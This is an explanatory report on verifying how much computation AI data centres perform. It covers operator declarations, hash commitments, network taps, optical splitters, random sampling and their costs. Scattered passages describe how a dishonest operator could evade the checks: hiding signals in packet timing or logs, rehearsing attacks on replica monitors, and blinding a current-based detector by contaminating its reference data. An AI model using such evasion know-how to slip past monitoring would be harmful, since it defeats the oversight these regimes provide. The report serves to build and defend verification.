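# Verifying how much computation an AI cluster performs: network taps, throughput accounting and numerical fingerprints

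## What is checked, who checks it, and how an AI cluster is built

AI compute verification means checking an operator's account of the work its AI data centre did. Interest in it comes from the prospect that states or companies may agree to limit some kinds of AI work, such as training beyond a certain scale or widely releasing a model before anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. Each side would want evidence that the other was complying.

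An inspector can count the chips in a building more easily than determine their use, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a survey by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, point out that determining what a data centre is used for is much harder than locating it. Testing a company's public products is not enough, because the tests don't reveal private uses, and a dishonest company might recognise the tester and make its products appear compliant.

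### Accuracy and completeness

The approach in the survey starts from declarations. The operator reports, in confidence, what its large clusters did. Each declared workload is a training or inference job, together with its model, code, inputs, outputs, time and hardware. An inspector then has two questions to ask:

- Are the declarations accurate? That is, did the declared job really produce the declared result? (Subgoal 1.A in the survey.)
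- Are they complete? That is, do they cover everything the declared cluster did? (Subgoal 2.A.)

Suppose an operator serves customers for twenty hours a day and spends the other four on a training run. If it truthfully declares the twenty hours but omits the training run, every declaration passes an accuracy check, and only a completeness check can catch the omission. If it instead declares the training run as serving customers, all twenty-four hours are accounted for, and only an accuracy check can catch the false entry.

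Baker and colleagues list two more subgoals, which need other methods. The first (1.B) is to check whether accurately declared work obeys the rules, for example by evaluating the declared model for dangerous capabilities. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring hardware, does not address this subgoal either. The second (2.B) is to check that nobody has another, undeclared cluster, which is a job for chip inspections and intelligence agencies and is outside the scope here. It still matters, because a sensible cheat picks the easiest route. A verification regime is therefore about as strong as its weakest part, and even perfect monitoring of a declared cluster would not reveal a hidden one.

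There is less agreement on how detailed the evidence has to be. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale use, meaning the amount of computation that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Methods that rely on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish a small violation from noise. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya wants much more detailed evidence that identifies every forward pass, or run of data through a model. He argues that totals, such as the amount of training computation or the split between training and inference, are of little use for determining whether an approved model did forbidden work. He also asks readers whether this attempts too much, which seems a fair question. Coarser evidence may be enough if an agreement only has to rule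 out months of secret training.

### Prover, verifier and the covert adversary

In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover operates the cluster and makes the declarations, and the verifier checks them. The prover might be a company or a government, and the verifier a public agency or a third party. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which each is a state that works with all its companies and has the best hacking capability in the world.

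In that case, the verifier trusts neither the prover nor the prover's chips, and the prover has to assume that the verifier wants to steal its training data, code and model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). Copying everything would give the verifier excellent evidence, but no prover would agree to it.

Hashes ease the conflict because the verifier can collect them while the prover keeps the data. A hash is a short digest that a fixed formula computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the digest or find other data with the same digest. If the verifier later demands the data behind a hash, the prover therefore cannot substitute something more innocent. This use of a hash is called a hash commitment.

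The other simplifying assumption concerns motive. Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: someone who will cheat, but only if the risk of exposure is low enough. Write *p* for the probability of detection, *C* for the cost to the cheat of getting caught and *G* for the expected gain. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

If the loss from exposure would be ten times the gain from a violation, any detection probability above 10% is enough to deter it. Random checks are attractive because a covert violator has to stay hidden every time, whereas an openly hostile attacker can try again after each failure. The prover commits to its records before the verifier picks some at random, so it cannot know in advance which ones will be checked. A secret project that runs for weeks leaves many records to sample, and one that fails its check is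 enough to start an investigation. Cankaya estimates that sampling becomes useful at hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period, a number that does not grow with the size of the cluster.

Much depends on this assumption, and it can fail in several ways. A failed check does not reveal its cause, which might be cheating, a stray bit flip or a bug in the verifier's own software. A prover who can plausibly blame a malfunction faces a lower *C*, but a verifier who treats every bug as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes measuring the usual false alarms beforehand and agreeing on steps of escalating disclosure, but leaves those steps to be worked out. A state can also rehearse attacks in secret on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only those that work reliably. Finally, *G* may be enormous if a government believes that secret AI progress would give it a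 decisive lead, and a modest *p* would then not deter it.

### Inside the cluster

An AI cluster does its arithmetic on accelerators, chips designed for the huge matrix multiplications in AI models. The best-known are graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100, and Google makes its own kind, the TPU. A server is a box containing several accelerators, eight in a typical H100 machine, plus ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers sit in racks, and suppliers sell them in scalable units, which are blocks of servers with standard wiring that a data centre can repeat. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, uses a Supermicro block of 32 servers and 256 GPUs. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs would have about 780 such blocks.

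A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators joined by links so fast that they can work almost as one processor. The links are usually copper, which is cheap over a few metres, while longer runs need optical fibre. In an H100 server, the domain is the eight GPUs in the box. In Nvidia's newer NVL72, it is a whole rack of 72, and a version with 576 is expected, according to the research note. Google's TPU pods can connect more than 9,000 accelerators without sending traffic to another pod. As these domains grow, a verifier's work gets harder, because a job that fits inside one may never send data over a cable that is easy to monitor.

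The cluster also has internal networks, or fabrics, beyond the scale-up domain. The compute fabric carries intermediate results between accelerators, and the storage fabric carries data sets and saved models between servers and disks. Another network, usually ordinary Ethernet, carries prompts and administrators' commands in and answers out. Traffic between the data centre and the outside world is called north-south traffic, and traffic between machines inside it is called east-west traffic. Some data centres keep the networks physically separate, while others run storage and user traffic through the same switches.

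### What the cluster computes

To train a model, the accelerators run examples through it, measure the error, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. When many accelerators share the job, they have to combine their adjustments, which puts a heavy load on the compute fabric. Inference is the use of a finished model. A language model's input and output both consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

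Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the prompt, many tokens at a time, and stores intermediate results in the key-value cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, using the cache at each step. Prefill is mostly arithmetic, whereas decode spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Large operators often run the two stages on separate servers and send the cache from one to the other.

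A decode server advances many conversations together, because fetching all the weights to produce a single token for one user would be wasteful. The number of conversations it handles in one pass is the batch size, which rises and falls with demand. Cankaya's system overview lists five things that determine the last digits of a result, including the type of chip and the software version. Batch size is the only one of the five that changes while the service is running, so a verifier who wants to reproduce an output exactly needs a record of it.

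The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of cloud providers, gives the basic sum:

compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

A cluster of 256 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs about 8.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in a day if it runs at 40% of that peak. This estimate depends on the utilisation and the active seconds, which in the proposed audits come from the provider's own logs and bills. A suspicious verifier doubts those same records.

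### A worked example: 256 GPUs

In his research note, Cankaya uses the example of the block of 32 servers, with 256 H100-class GPUs, all busy serving a large language model. He bases its speeds on figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its own service, which ran on H800s, a variant of the H100. DeepSeek reported an average of about 73,700 input tokens per second for each prefill server and about 14,800 output tokens per second for each decode server. It spread a prefill unit over 4 servers and a decode unit over 18. Cankaya keeps roughly that ratio, assigning 6 of the 32 servers to prefill and 26 to decode.

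| | Servers | GPUs | Tokens per second per server | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 6 | 48 | 73,700 (input) | about 442,000 |
| Decode | 26 | 208 | 14,800 (output) | about 385,000 |

The block would generate around 33 billion tokens a day. These totals are extrapolations, not measurements. The input rate also includes cache hits, which are parts of prompts whose intermediate results were already stored, so the prefill servers did less arithmetic than 73,700 tokens a second would suggest. DeepSeek reported averages, so a verifier who treated them as the hardware's limit would underestimate what the cluster could do.

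The block has far fewer chips than the survey's threshold of thousands. It is better thought of as the unit a verifier might use for accounting.

### Where the idea came from, and who wants it now

The field is young, and Baker and colleagues count only a handful of papers on verifying frontier AI between 2023 and 2025. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper on monitoring the computation behind large training runs is an early reference point, and Baker and colleagues build on its discussion of which rules a verifier could enforce. They took the starting point for their subgoals from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has had decades to refine its methods. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, initiated by the Future of Life Institute. The participants mostly agreed on a minimal design, in which the prover declares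 its workloads and the verifier checks them with add-on devices and a small, tightly sealed cluster. They disagreed on how much the existence of working tools would change political leaders' minds.

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but the reports cited here do not mention checks on what a data centre computes. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing models and had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After the leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed to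 keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contained this agreement, and quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an export rule on chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s, about three of the blocks in the worked example. The rule relies on data centres' answers to questions about their customers. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk welcomed the rule but said that everything would depend on enforcement. There is also some public support for restraint. *How could the US and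 China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for lay readers, cites a poll from early October in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast.

### What people have built and tested

No one has yet demonstrated a complete verification system on an AI cluster. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined prover could probably get around the technical methods until research had progressed substantially. Since then, some parts of such a system have gone from written proposals to laboratory experiments. The table draws mainly on Cankaya's two technical pieces.

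| Part | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps, which copy traffic for inspection | Commercial devices, in use at stock exchanges and in telecoms | A working prototype for AI verification |
| Taps that two rivals could both accept | A schematic design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* | Engineering tests and attempts to break it |
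| Active wardens, which scrub hidden signals from traffic | A device from Rice University, on a programmable switch | A version in fixed, inspectable circuitry |
| Exact re-execution of inference | A proof-of-concept emulator, shown on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3 4B | Efficient software |
| Memory challenges, which test what a machine is holding | Early experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design | Proof that timing over a network can tell one server's memory from another's |

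Some of the newest data come from electrical measurements. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 and fitted a detector only to permitted work (prefill, decode and idling). The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. The result is strong, but it covers only one GPU running a small model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson did not test an operator who tunes the disguise against the detector, and found that an operator who slips some training into the reference recordings can blind the detector without setting off any alarm.

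## What a network tap can see at each level of the cluster

The data a network tap captures depends on which cable's traffic it copies. A tap at the edge of the building captures customers' questions and the model's answers, while a tap between two racks may capture only long arrays of numbers from the middle of a calculation.

Data centre networks are built in levels. Servers connect to the switches of their own unit, and further switches connect the units. As Cankaya explains in his research note, north-south traffic must pass through every level of its network when entering or leaving the data centre, so taps at the edge capture all of it. East-west traffic, which runs between servers inside the data centre, rises only to the level that connects the two servers. A tap on the links between units therefore captures traffic between units but misses everything that two servers in the same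 unit exchange.

The table lists the levels from the cluster's edge inwards. Gradients are the adjustments to a model's weights calculated during training, activations are a model's intermediate results, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model, often saved partway through training.

| Tap point | What crosses it | What a recording can establish | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-south links at the building's edge | Prompts, answers, operators' commands, training scripts, uploaded files | Which jobs people requested and what left the building | Computation whose results stay inside or leave in disguise |
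| Storage fabric | Datasets, model weights, checkpoints | Which models and data the servers loaded, and when a training run saved its progress | Extra work by a declared model that is already in memory |
| Compute fabric between units | Gradients, in training that spans several units | Whether units trained together, and whether a captured sample matches the declared run | Any job that fits inside one unit |
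| Compute fabric inside a unit | Activations, key-value caches, gradients | Individual steps of inference or training | Work within one server or one copper-linked rack |
| Links inside a scale-up domain | The same kinds of data, at much higher speed | Nearly all cooperation between chips | Work on a single chip |

The last row is mostly theoretical for now, because tapping these mostly copper links would require help from the hardware's makers.

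### What each level adds

In theory, perfect north-south taps would make all the others unnecessary, because an operator running a secret job has to get instructions in and results out across the cluster's edge. Incoming traffic is hard to police because customers can type whatever they like and a secret instruction can look like an ordinary prompt. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore concentrates on outgoing traffic. Its taps are meant to keep a forbidden model, or anything else of much size, from leaving the building unnoticed, though they would not directly stop anyone from training such a model.

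That would remove a lot of the benefit of cheating, but not all of it, because some valuable results are short. For example, an operator might run a secret experiment to find out which of two training methods works better, and the result would fit in a single bit.

An undeclared model usually has to be loaded from disk before anyone can use it, and a long training run has to read its data and save its progress. Storage taps would capture all of this. They would not help against an operator who openly loads an approved model and then gives it forbidden work, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to catch.

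A small capture from the compute fabric can reflect a lot of computation. A slice of key-value cache can identify inference on tens of thousands of tokens, and one gradient reflects at least a whole batch of training examples. These arrays are so large that two different computations practically never produce the same one. To interpret them, though, a verifier needs an account of which job they belong to. There is no established way yet to confirm from the traffic between a cluster's accelerators that the cluster ran only the claimed job, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. The traffic may be most useful for ruling out secret jobs. If a secret job could not run efficiently without a certain link, and everything captured on that link fits the declared work, the verifier can rule that job out.

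This doesn't work if the job never uses the link. A frontier training run could run entirely inside one of Google's TPU pods, and Cankaya expects that even a single rack of Nvidia's planned 576-accelerator system could train a model that counts as frontier today. A verifier checking an operator with that hardware would have to rely on the storage and north-south taps, unless someone finds a way to tap the rack itself.

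Real wiring is often less cleanly separated than in the table. Where storage and user traffic share switches, the verifier needs at least one tap on every path of interest, and a second tap further along can expose traffic that took an unexpected route. Separate networks make this easier, because a wire's position is better evidence of its purpose than the addresses on its packets, which the operator's software writes.

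### Passive and active taps

A passive tap diverts part of the light in an optical fibre to a second receiver. This weakens the main signal, but it adds no delay and can't change the message. An active tap receives each packet and sends it on again, so it can hold packets back, release them on a fixed schedule and rewrite their headers (the delivery information wrapped around the content), all of which help remove hidden signals.

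Cankaya prefers passive taps for the traffic between accelerators, where even a small delay hurts performance, and active taps for north-south links at the cluster's edge. A delay matters much less there because a language model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token.

Active taps have two drawbacks for the operator. If one fails, it cuts off the machines behind it. Cankaya estimates the revenue from a block of servers at $100,000 a day, assuming 50 billion output tokens at $2 per million. With the 33 billion tokens of the 256-GPU example, the revenue would be about $67,000. An active tap could also alter the traffic passing through it, and the operator has no reason to trust a device that the verifier supplied. Cankaya proposes putting a passive tap on either side of the active one so that the operator can compare what went in with what came out.

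### Drawing a perimeter

Taps are no use if traffic can go around them. In Cankaya's system overview, the untrusted machines are grouped inside a perimeter and can communicate across it only over tapped links. Guards, cameras and inspections have to ensure there is no other way in or out. A link to the same company's data centre in another city counts as an external link. Communication within the perimeter is unrestricted.

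The prover and verifier would negotiate how much of the cluster to put inside each perimeter, and the right size depends on the work. Large operators run many copies of a model side by side. Copies that serve customers can run independently. In joint training, each copy processes its own share of the examples, and the copies must then combine their gradients before the next step. A full set of gradients contains one number for every weight in the model.

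Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights:

- **Training.** At two bytes per number, a set of gradients takes up 1.342 TB. If each copy of the model sends and receives one set per step, and a step takes ten seconds, it exchanges about 270 GB every second.
- **Inference.** A group of 72 GPUs produces at most around 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, that is about 1.4 MB every second.

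On these figures, training needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic as inference. This somewhat overstates the gap, because two bytes is the size of a bare token. If each token travelled in 250 bytes of packaging, as in the estimate below, inference would need 180 MB a second, and training would still need about 1,500 times as much.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured traffic between two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. In one comparison, training averaged about 1 GB a second, while inference stayed around 10 kB a second. Both workloads began with a burst of traffic as the servers loaded the model. The results support the reasoning about traffic, but the test was small, and software on the servers, not a tap, measured the traffic. The gap may be narrower for some kinds of training. Copies of the model can combine their gradients less often, and reinforcement learning, in which a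 model improves by trial and error, consists largely of inference.

An inference perimeter can therefore be as small as a few hundred accelerators, so the block of 256 GPUs is about the right size. The heavy traffic, such as key-value caches and the activations of a model spread over several servers, stays inside, and the taps only need to capture tokens, commands and files. For training, the verifier can either draw the perimeter around every machine in the run, which may mean the whole cluster, or keep the perimeters small and tap the gradient exchange and checkpoints that cross them. The second option involves so much data that the verifier would probably have to rely on random samples.

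A small perimeter limits the size of a secret job, because a job that needs more machines than the perimeter contains has to send traffic past a tap. It doesn't prevent a training run small enough to fit inside. A small perimeter can also leave the disks outside and the accelerators inside, so that every model has to be loaded through the tap. Loading DeepSeek-R1 at two bytes per weight over a 10 Gb/s link would take about 18 minutes. An operator could tolerate that occasionally, but the verifier has to size the taps for model loading as well as tokens.

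### The cost of tapping the edge

Cankaya's estimate for north-south traffic starts from the 385,000 output tokens a second in the 256-GPU example. A chatbot usually sends its answer piece by piece, and in OpenAI's format each piece comes with a label giving the model's name, the time and other details. A message containing only the word "Hello" is 228 characters long. Cankaya rounds this up to 250 bytes and assumes one token per message:

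385,000 tokens per second × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB per second ≈ 0.77 Gb/s

Prompts add little traffic, because they arrive whole and need no label for each token. At four characters per token, the block's 442,000 input tokens a second come to 1.8 MB a second, about 2% of the outgoing traffic. An ordinary 10 Gb/s network card could handle the combined traffic using less than 10% of its capacity.

For a site with 200,000 GPUs, or about 780 such blocks, the combined traffic would be about 600 Gb/s. To leave a wide margin, Cankaya prices a system for 100 times as much, or 60 Tb/s. That system would need about 150 FPGAs (chips whose circuits the owner can configure after manufacture), each handling 400 Gb/s. It would also need about 300 transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, because an active tap has to both receive and resend the traffic.

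| Part | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGAs | 150 | $5,000 | $750,000 |
| Transceivers | 300 | $450 | $135,000 |
| All parts | | | $885,000 |

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, a site of this size, cost $9.3 billion. The parts would cost about 0.01% of that.

This price covers only the components. It excludes the engineering, the guards and inspections that stop anyone from bypassing the taps, and the operator's archive, which could easily cost more than the taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a year of outgoing text from 100,000 GPUs would take up to 1,260 petabytes, or roughly €22.5 million in hard drives. That assumes the operator keeps every label and compresses nothing, so the true figure should be far lower. Even the upper bound is less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

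The same paper estimates a similar amount of traffic, at 40 GB/s (320 Gb/s) for 100,000 GPUs, or 640 Gb/s if doubled to match Colossus. This agreement offers only limited reassurance because both estimates use DeepSeek's published speeds and OpenAI's message format, and any mistake in those inputs would affect both.

The weak point is the unknown volume of real traffic at the edge of an AI data centre. Cankaya had no data on it, and describes his 600 Gb/s as the minimum for a site fully occupied with inference. Real sites also move datasets, logs, software updates and administrators' sessions. He checked image generation as a possible problem and found that a fast image model on H100s produced about 300 times as much output per GPU-hour as a language model. The labels already inflate text by a broadly similar factor, which reduces the concern.

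Unknown traffic probably wouldn't make the taps unaffordable. If the price rises in proportion, traffic would have to reach 10,000 times the estimate before the parts cost 1% of the site. The composition of the traffic is the bigger worry. Cankaya notes that much of the traffic on these links, even right at the server, has nothing to do with training or inference. A verifier can check an answer against the prompt and model that produced it, but can't check a temperature reading or an error log this way, so an operator could use one to carry a message. Cankaya asks engineers how far they could require everything leaving a cluster to follow from what went in.

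### The precedent of the stock exchanges

The best evidence that taps work at scale comes from finance. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, installed 60 tapping devices when it upgraded the network connecting traders' computers to its Eurex and Xetra markets. The devices went live in summer 2017, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. Arista, which sells them, says in a case study that they record traffic on many 10 Gb/s lines without losing packets and timestamp it to within a nanosecond. Slides from Deutsche Börse (2018) show passive taps on more than 260 lines that carry traders' orders. If all of these run at 10 Gb/s, their combined capacity is 2.6 Tb/s, about four times Cankaya's estimate for the edge of a 200,000-GPU site.

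So capturing the traffic is a solved problem. It is less clear that the precedent applies when the parties distrust each other. Cankaya argues that it does, because traders try to hide their behaviour while regulators demand complete, timestamped records, which European market rules do require. But Arista's case study describes an exchange monitoring its own network to establish the order in which trades arrived, treat its customers equally and find faults. The exchange owns the cables and can read what it records. Honest traders also benefit, because the records show whether they got fair access.

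An AI verifier would have none of these advantages. Its taps would sit in the suspect's building, on cables between machines the suspect controls, and it would not be allowed to read the contents of the traffic. A dishonest trader generally has to place an order to profit, and the order appears in the record, whereas a dishonest AI operator could hide a message in the timing of innocent-looking packets. Police phone tapping is a little closer, since an outside authority wants the data and the network's owner has to provide access, but the owner is not usually the suspect.

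Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo Design in 2026 with prototypes that use physical taps. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo says it is using a rack of Nvidia H200s to build a pilot that will combine taps with recomputation of the recorded work.

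## Tapping east-west links: splitting light, sampling and cost

Cankaya's research note proposes tapping the links inside an AI data centre with passive optical splitters and randomly sampling the copied traffic. The parts are ordinary, but these links carry far more traffic than those at the data centre's edge, and the margins are thinner.

### How a splitter divides the light

An optical splitter has one fibre going in and two coming out. Manufacturers make the simplest kind by fusing two glass fibres so that some of the light crosses from one core to the other. Most of the light continues to its destination, and the rest goes to the monitoring equipment. The splitter contains no electronics. Cankaya's system overview describes it as "glass touching glass", which both sides could inspect with a microscope, an advantage when neither trusts the other's chips.

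Most links use a separate fibre for each direction, so a tap needs two splitters. Gigamon's *Understanding Network TAPs* (2019) recommends sending the two copies over separate monitoring cables, because their combined traffic could overload a single cable.

Engineers measure the lost light in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which losses along a cable simply add up. If a fraction *f* of the light gets through, the loss is

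loss in dB = −10 × log₁₀(*f*).

A 90/10 splitter passes on 90% of the light, a loss of 0.46 dB. The copy gets 10%, a loss of 10 dB.

Each type of link has a maximum loss, and the link's total loss, including the tap's, must stay within it. The example below is a 100-metre 400G-DR4 link, which carries 400 Gb/s over single-mode fibre. It passes through four connectors, as in Nvidia's reference design. The component losses are from Cankaya. The limit is 2.7 dB when the connectors reflect more light than the specification assumes, and somewhat higher when they reflect less.

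| Loss in dB | 90/10 splitter | 95/5 splitter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m of fibre, at 0.4 dB per km | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Four connectors, at 0.35 dB each | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Light diverted to the copy | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Splitter imperfections and two splices | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total | 2.20 | 1.96 |
| Margin below 2.7 dB | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Running the cable directly between the devices removes two connectors and adds 0.70 dB to each margin. Cankaya concludes that single-mode links between units can take either splitter with either kind of cabling. But he calls a link feasible only if it has at least 1.5 dB to spare, and marginal if it has between 0.5 and 1.5 dB. Under the strict limit used here, all four combinations are marginal. Links between units may also pass through more than four connectors.

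Commercial devices may lose a little more than the table shows. NEOX Networks' *PacketRaven Network TAP*, a product page for taps on links up to 400 Gb/s, lists typical losses with a 70/30 splitter of about 2 dB for the main signal and 6 dB for the copy, compared with 1.5 and 5.2 dB from the formula.

Some evidence suggests that real links tolerate more light loss than the standard allows. Corning, a cable maker that also sells taps, tested a DR4 transceiver that received −11.0 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) without a single bit error. The specification requires −5.9 dBm, which is more than three times as much light.

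I wouldn't generalise from one bench test to a whole data centre, though.

In a large fleet, the weakest links matter more than a typical one, because a brief fault on one link can interrupt a training job that spans thousands of accelerators. Telemetry from Meta's data centres, which Cankaya cites, shows a wide spread in received light, with a tail of links that get very little. He expects even 0.5 dB of extra loss to raise the failure rate measurably. Temperature shifts reduce a link's margin further, as Cisco's *The Critical Role of High-Quality Optics in AI Networks* explains. The 95/5 splitter, which diverts less light, therefore looks like the safer choice for the operator.

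### Why multimode links are harder

Single-mode fibre has a core about 9 micrometres wide, which leaves the light only one path. Multimode fibre has a core of about 50 micrometres, which lets light take many paths of different lengths. Pulses therefore blur as they travel, and the 400 Gb/s version Cankaya considers reaches only 100 metres. But its lasers are cheap, and many links inside a scalable unit use it.

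He calculates that these links can tolerate a splitter only if it diverts no more than 5% of the light and the cable runs directly between devices. Nvidia's standard patch panels use up the margin for signal loss. Even when a link can tolerate the splitter, the diverted signal is probably too weak to read, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength that multimode links use.

An operator could replace the multimode parts with single-mode ones. Where traffic crosses several layers of switches, only one layer needs the replacement. Cankaya estimates the cost at about 0.1% of the data centre's total if the buyer specifies the parts from the start, and about 1% for a full retrofit. Alternatively, the verifier could leave traffic inside the unit unmonitored. The problem should shrink as the industry moves to single-mode fibre for faster links.

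### Reading the copy

A splitter that takes less light from the main signal produces a weaker copy. A DR4 link divides its data into four lanes, and a typical transmitter sends each lane at 0 to +3 dBm. A 90/10 splitter leaves the copy with −10 to −7 dBm per lane, and a 95/5 splitter leaves it with −13 to −10 dBm. The table compares those levels with the weakest signals that three receivers in Cankaya's note can read. A negative number in the table means the copy is too weak for that receiver.

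| Receiver, with the weakest signal it can read | Spare signal at 90/10 | Spare signal at 95/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory photodiode at today's lane speeds (−9.7 dBm) | −0.3 to +2.7 dB | −3.3 to −0.3 dB |
| Avalanche photodiode, in production (−12.1 dBm) | +2.1 to +5.1 dB | −0.9 to +2.1 dB |
| Laboratory photodiode at double the lane speed (−4.8 dBm) | −5.2 to −2.2 dB | −8.2 to −5.2 dB |

Imperfections and splices could remove up to another 0.3 dB. Avalanche photodiodes, which manufacturers already build into long-distance 400 Gb/s equipment, multiply the current that incoming light produces. With one, a 95/5 tap works if the transmitter is reasonably strong. Links with double the lane speed will almost certainly need an amplifier, and it is unclear whether the amplified signal would be clean enough.

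### Choosing links at random

Reading one copy is manageable, but a single unit has hundreds of links. Cankaya calculates the traffic between one 256-GPU unit and the others as

8 switches × 64 ports × 400 Gb/s = 204.8 Tb/s.

At full rate, that is 25.6 TB every second, or 2,200 petabytes a day. In less than 14 hours, the unit would exceed the 1,260 petabytes that the previous section gave for a year of outgoing text from 100,000 GPUs.

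If only some links were tapped, the operator could route a secret job over the others. Cankaya instead puts splitters on every link and sends all the copies to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the processors. The switch works directly on the light, so no electronics have to read the full 204.8 Tb/s. He suggests keeping 0.01% of the traffic, or about 20 Gb/s, which one processor can handle.

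If the switch picked a new link every second from 256, a secret job that kept 16 links busy for an hour would be sampled in about 225 of the 3,600 picks. A job that used a single link for ten seconds would have only a 4% chance of being sampled at all. Sampling therefore suits long jobs that communicate heavily, as large training runs usually do. The choice of link must also stay secret, because an operator who knew which link came next could pause the forbidden traffic on it.

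A one-millisecond capture is enough to identify a computation. On a 400 Gb/s fibre, it yields 50 MB, or 25 million numbers at two bytes each. To pass off a secret job as a declared one, an operator would need an innocent computation that produced nearly the same 25 million numbers.

### Labels for the samples

Without a record of which job the numbers belong to, a verifier would have to rerun the declared work and search through an enormous quantity of intermediate results for a match. Cankaya therefore wants the operator to attach a short label to each transfer, giving:

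- the job's identifier
- the type of data, such as a gradient, an activation or part of a key-value cache
- the layer of the model
- the position in the text or the training step.

The labels are tiny compared with the data. The tap only records the bits and doesn't have to interpret the labels or work out where an array begins. The verifier doesn't have to trust the labels either, because a false label points to a computation that should not reproduce the captured numbers.

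Training may need more detail than this list. When many copies of a model combine their gradients, the links often carry running totals from several machines rather than one machine's result. The label would have to identify which contributions a total already includes, and checking that total could mean rerunning the work of all those machines.

Hashes are also less useful here than at the edge, because the operator can't store all the traffic and a rerun that differs in the last digit of one number produces a completely different hash. Cankaya's more practical suggestion is for the taps to store the sampled arrays instead of hashes. He also considers having the operator record enough about its software and batch sizes to reproduce the traffic exactly, but calls this more speculative.

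### What the taps would cost

The storage fabric carries less traffic than the compute fabric, so the taps can plausibly hash all storage traffic. One unit has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s each, or 25.6 Tb/s in total, but they are mostly idle. Cankaya assumes an average load of 6%, based on DeepSeek's published figures for its file system, and provides for twice that, about 3 Tb/s. Units would share processors to absorb bursts, and the operator would have to avoid saturating every storage link at once.

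His figures imply a price of about $12 million for each 256-GPU unit, including its share of the building. The parts come to:

| Parts for one unit | Cost | Share of $12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: 3 to 6 FPGAs | $15,000–30,000 | 0.1–0.25% |
| Storage: receivers for 64 links | $20,000–30,000 | 0.2–0.25% |
| Storage, total | $35,000–60,000 | 0.3–0.5% |
| Storage, with new single-mode transceivers | about $72,000–97,000 | 0.6–0.8% |
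| Compute fabric between units: optical switch, FPGA and other parts | about $25,000 | 0.2% |

This recalculation explains a discrepancy in the research note, which puts the cost of storage taps at 0.3–0.5% in the main text but 0.6–0.75% in an appendix. The appendix describes its range as the cost before any new transceivers, but the itemised prices reach that range only with the new transceivers included. The lower figure is therefore probably right for a cluster that already has single-mode storage links. The number of FPGAs may be too low. His estimate for the edge assumes one FPGA for every 400 Gb/s. At that ratio, 3 Tb/s would need eight, and the total would rise to 0.5–0.6%.

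The compute estimate appears to count too few fibres. Cankaya prices an optical switch for 256 fibres, although eight switches with 64 ports each have 512 ports. The 256 could be the number of outgoing links, if half the ports face into the unit and half face out. Counting 400 Gb/s in each direction on those links gives the same 204.8 Tb/s. But each link has at least two fibres, one for each direction, so 256 links need at least 512 fibres. If they are DR4 links, which use four fibres in each direction, they need 2,048.

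If every fibre needed its own port, the sampler would need eight of the 256-port switches, at $10,000 to $15,000 each. Taps on the compute fabric would then cost roughly 0.8–1.1% of the unit's price instead of 0.2%. Transceivers that combine the four lanes on one fibre would avoid most of the added cost. Cankaya lists the multiple lanes among his unresolved questions.

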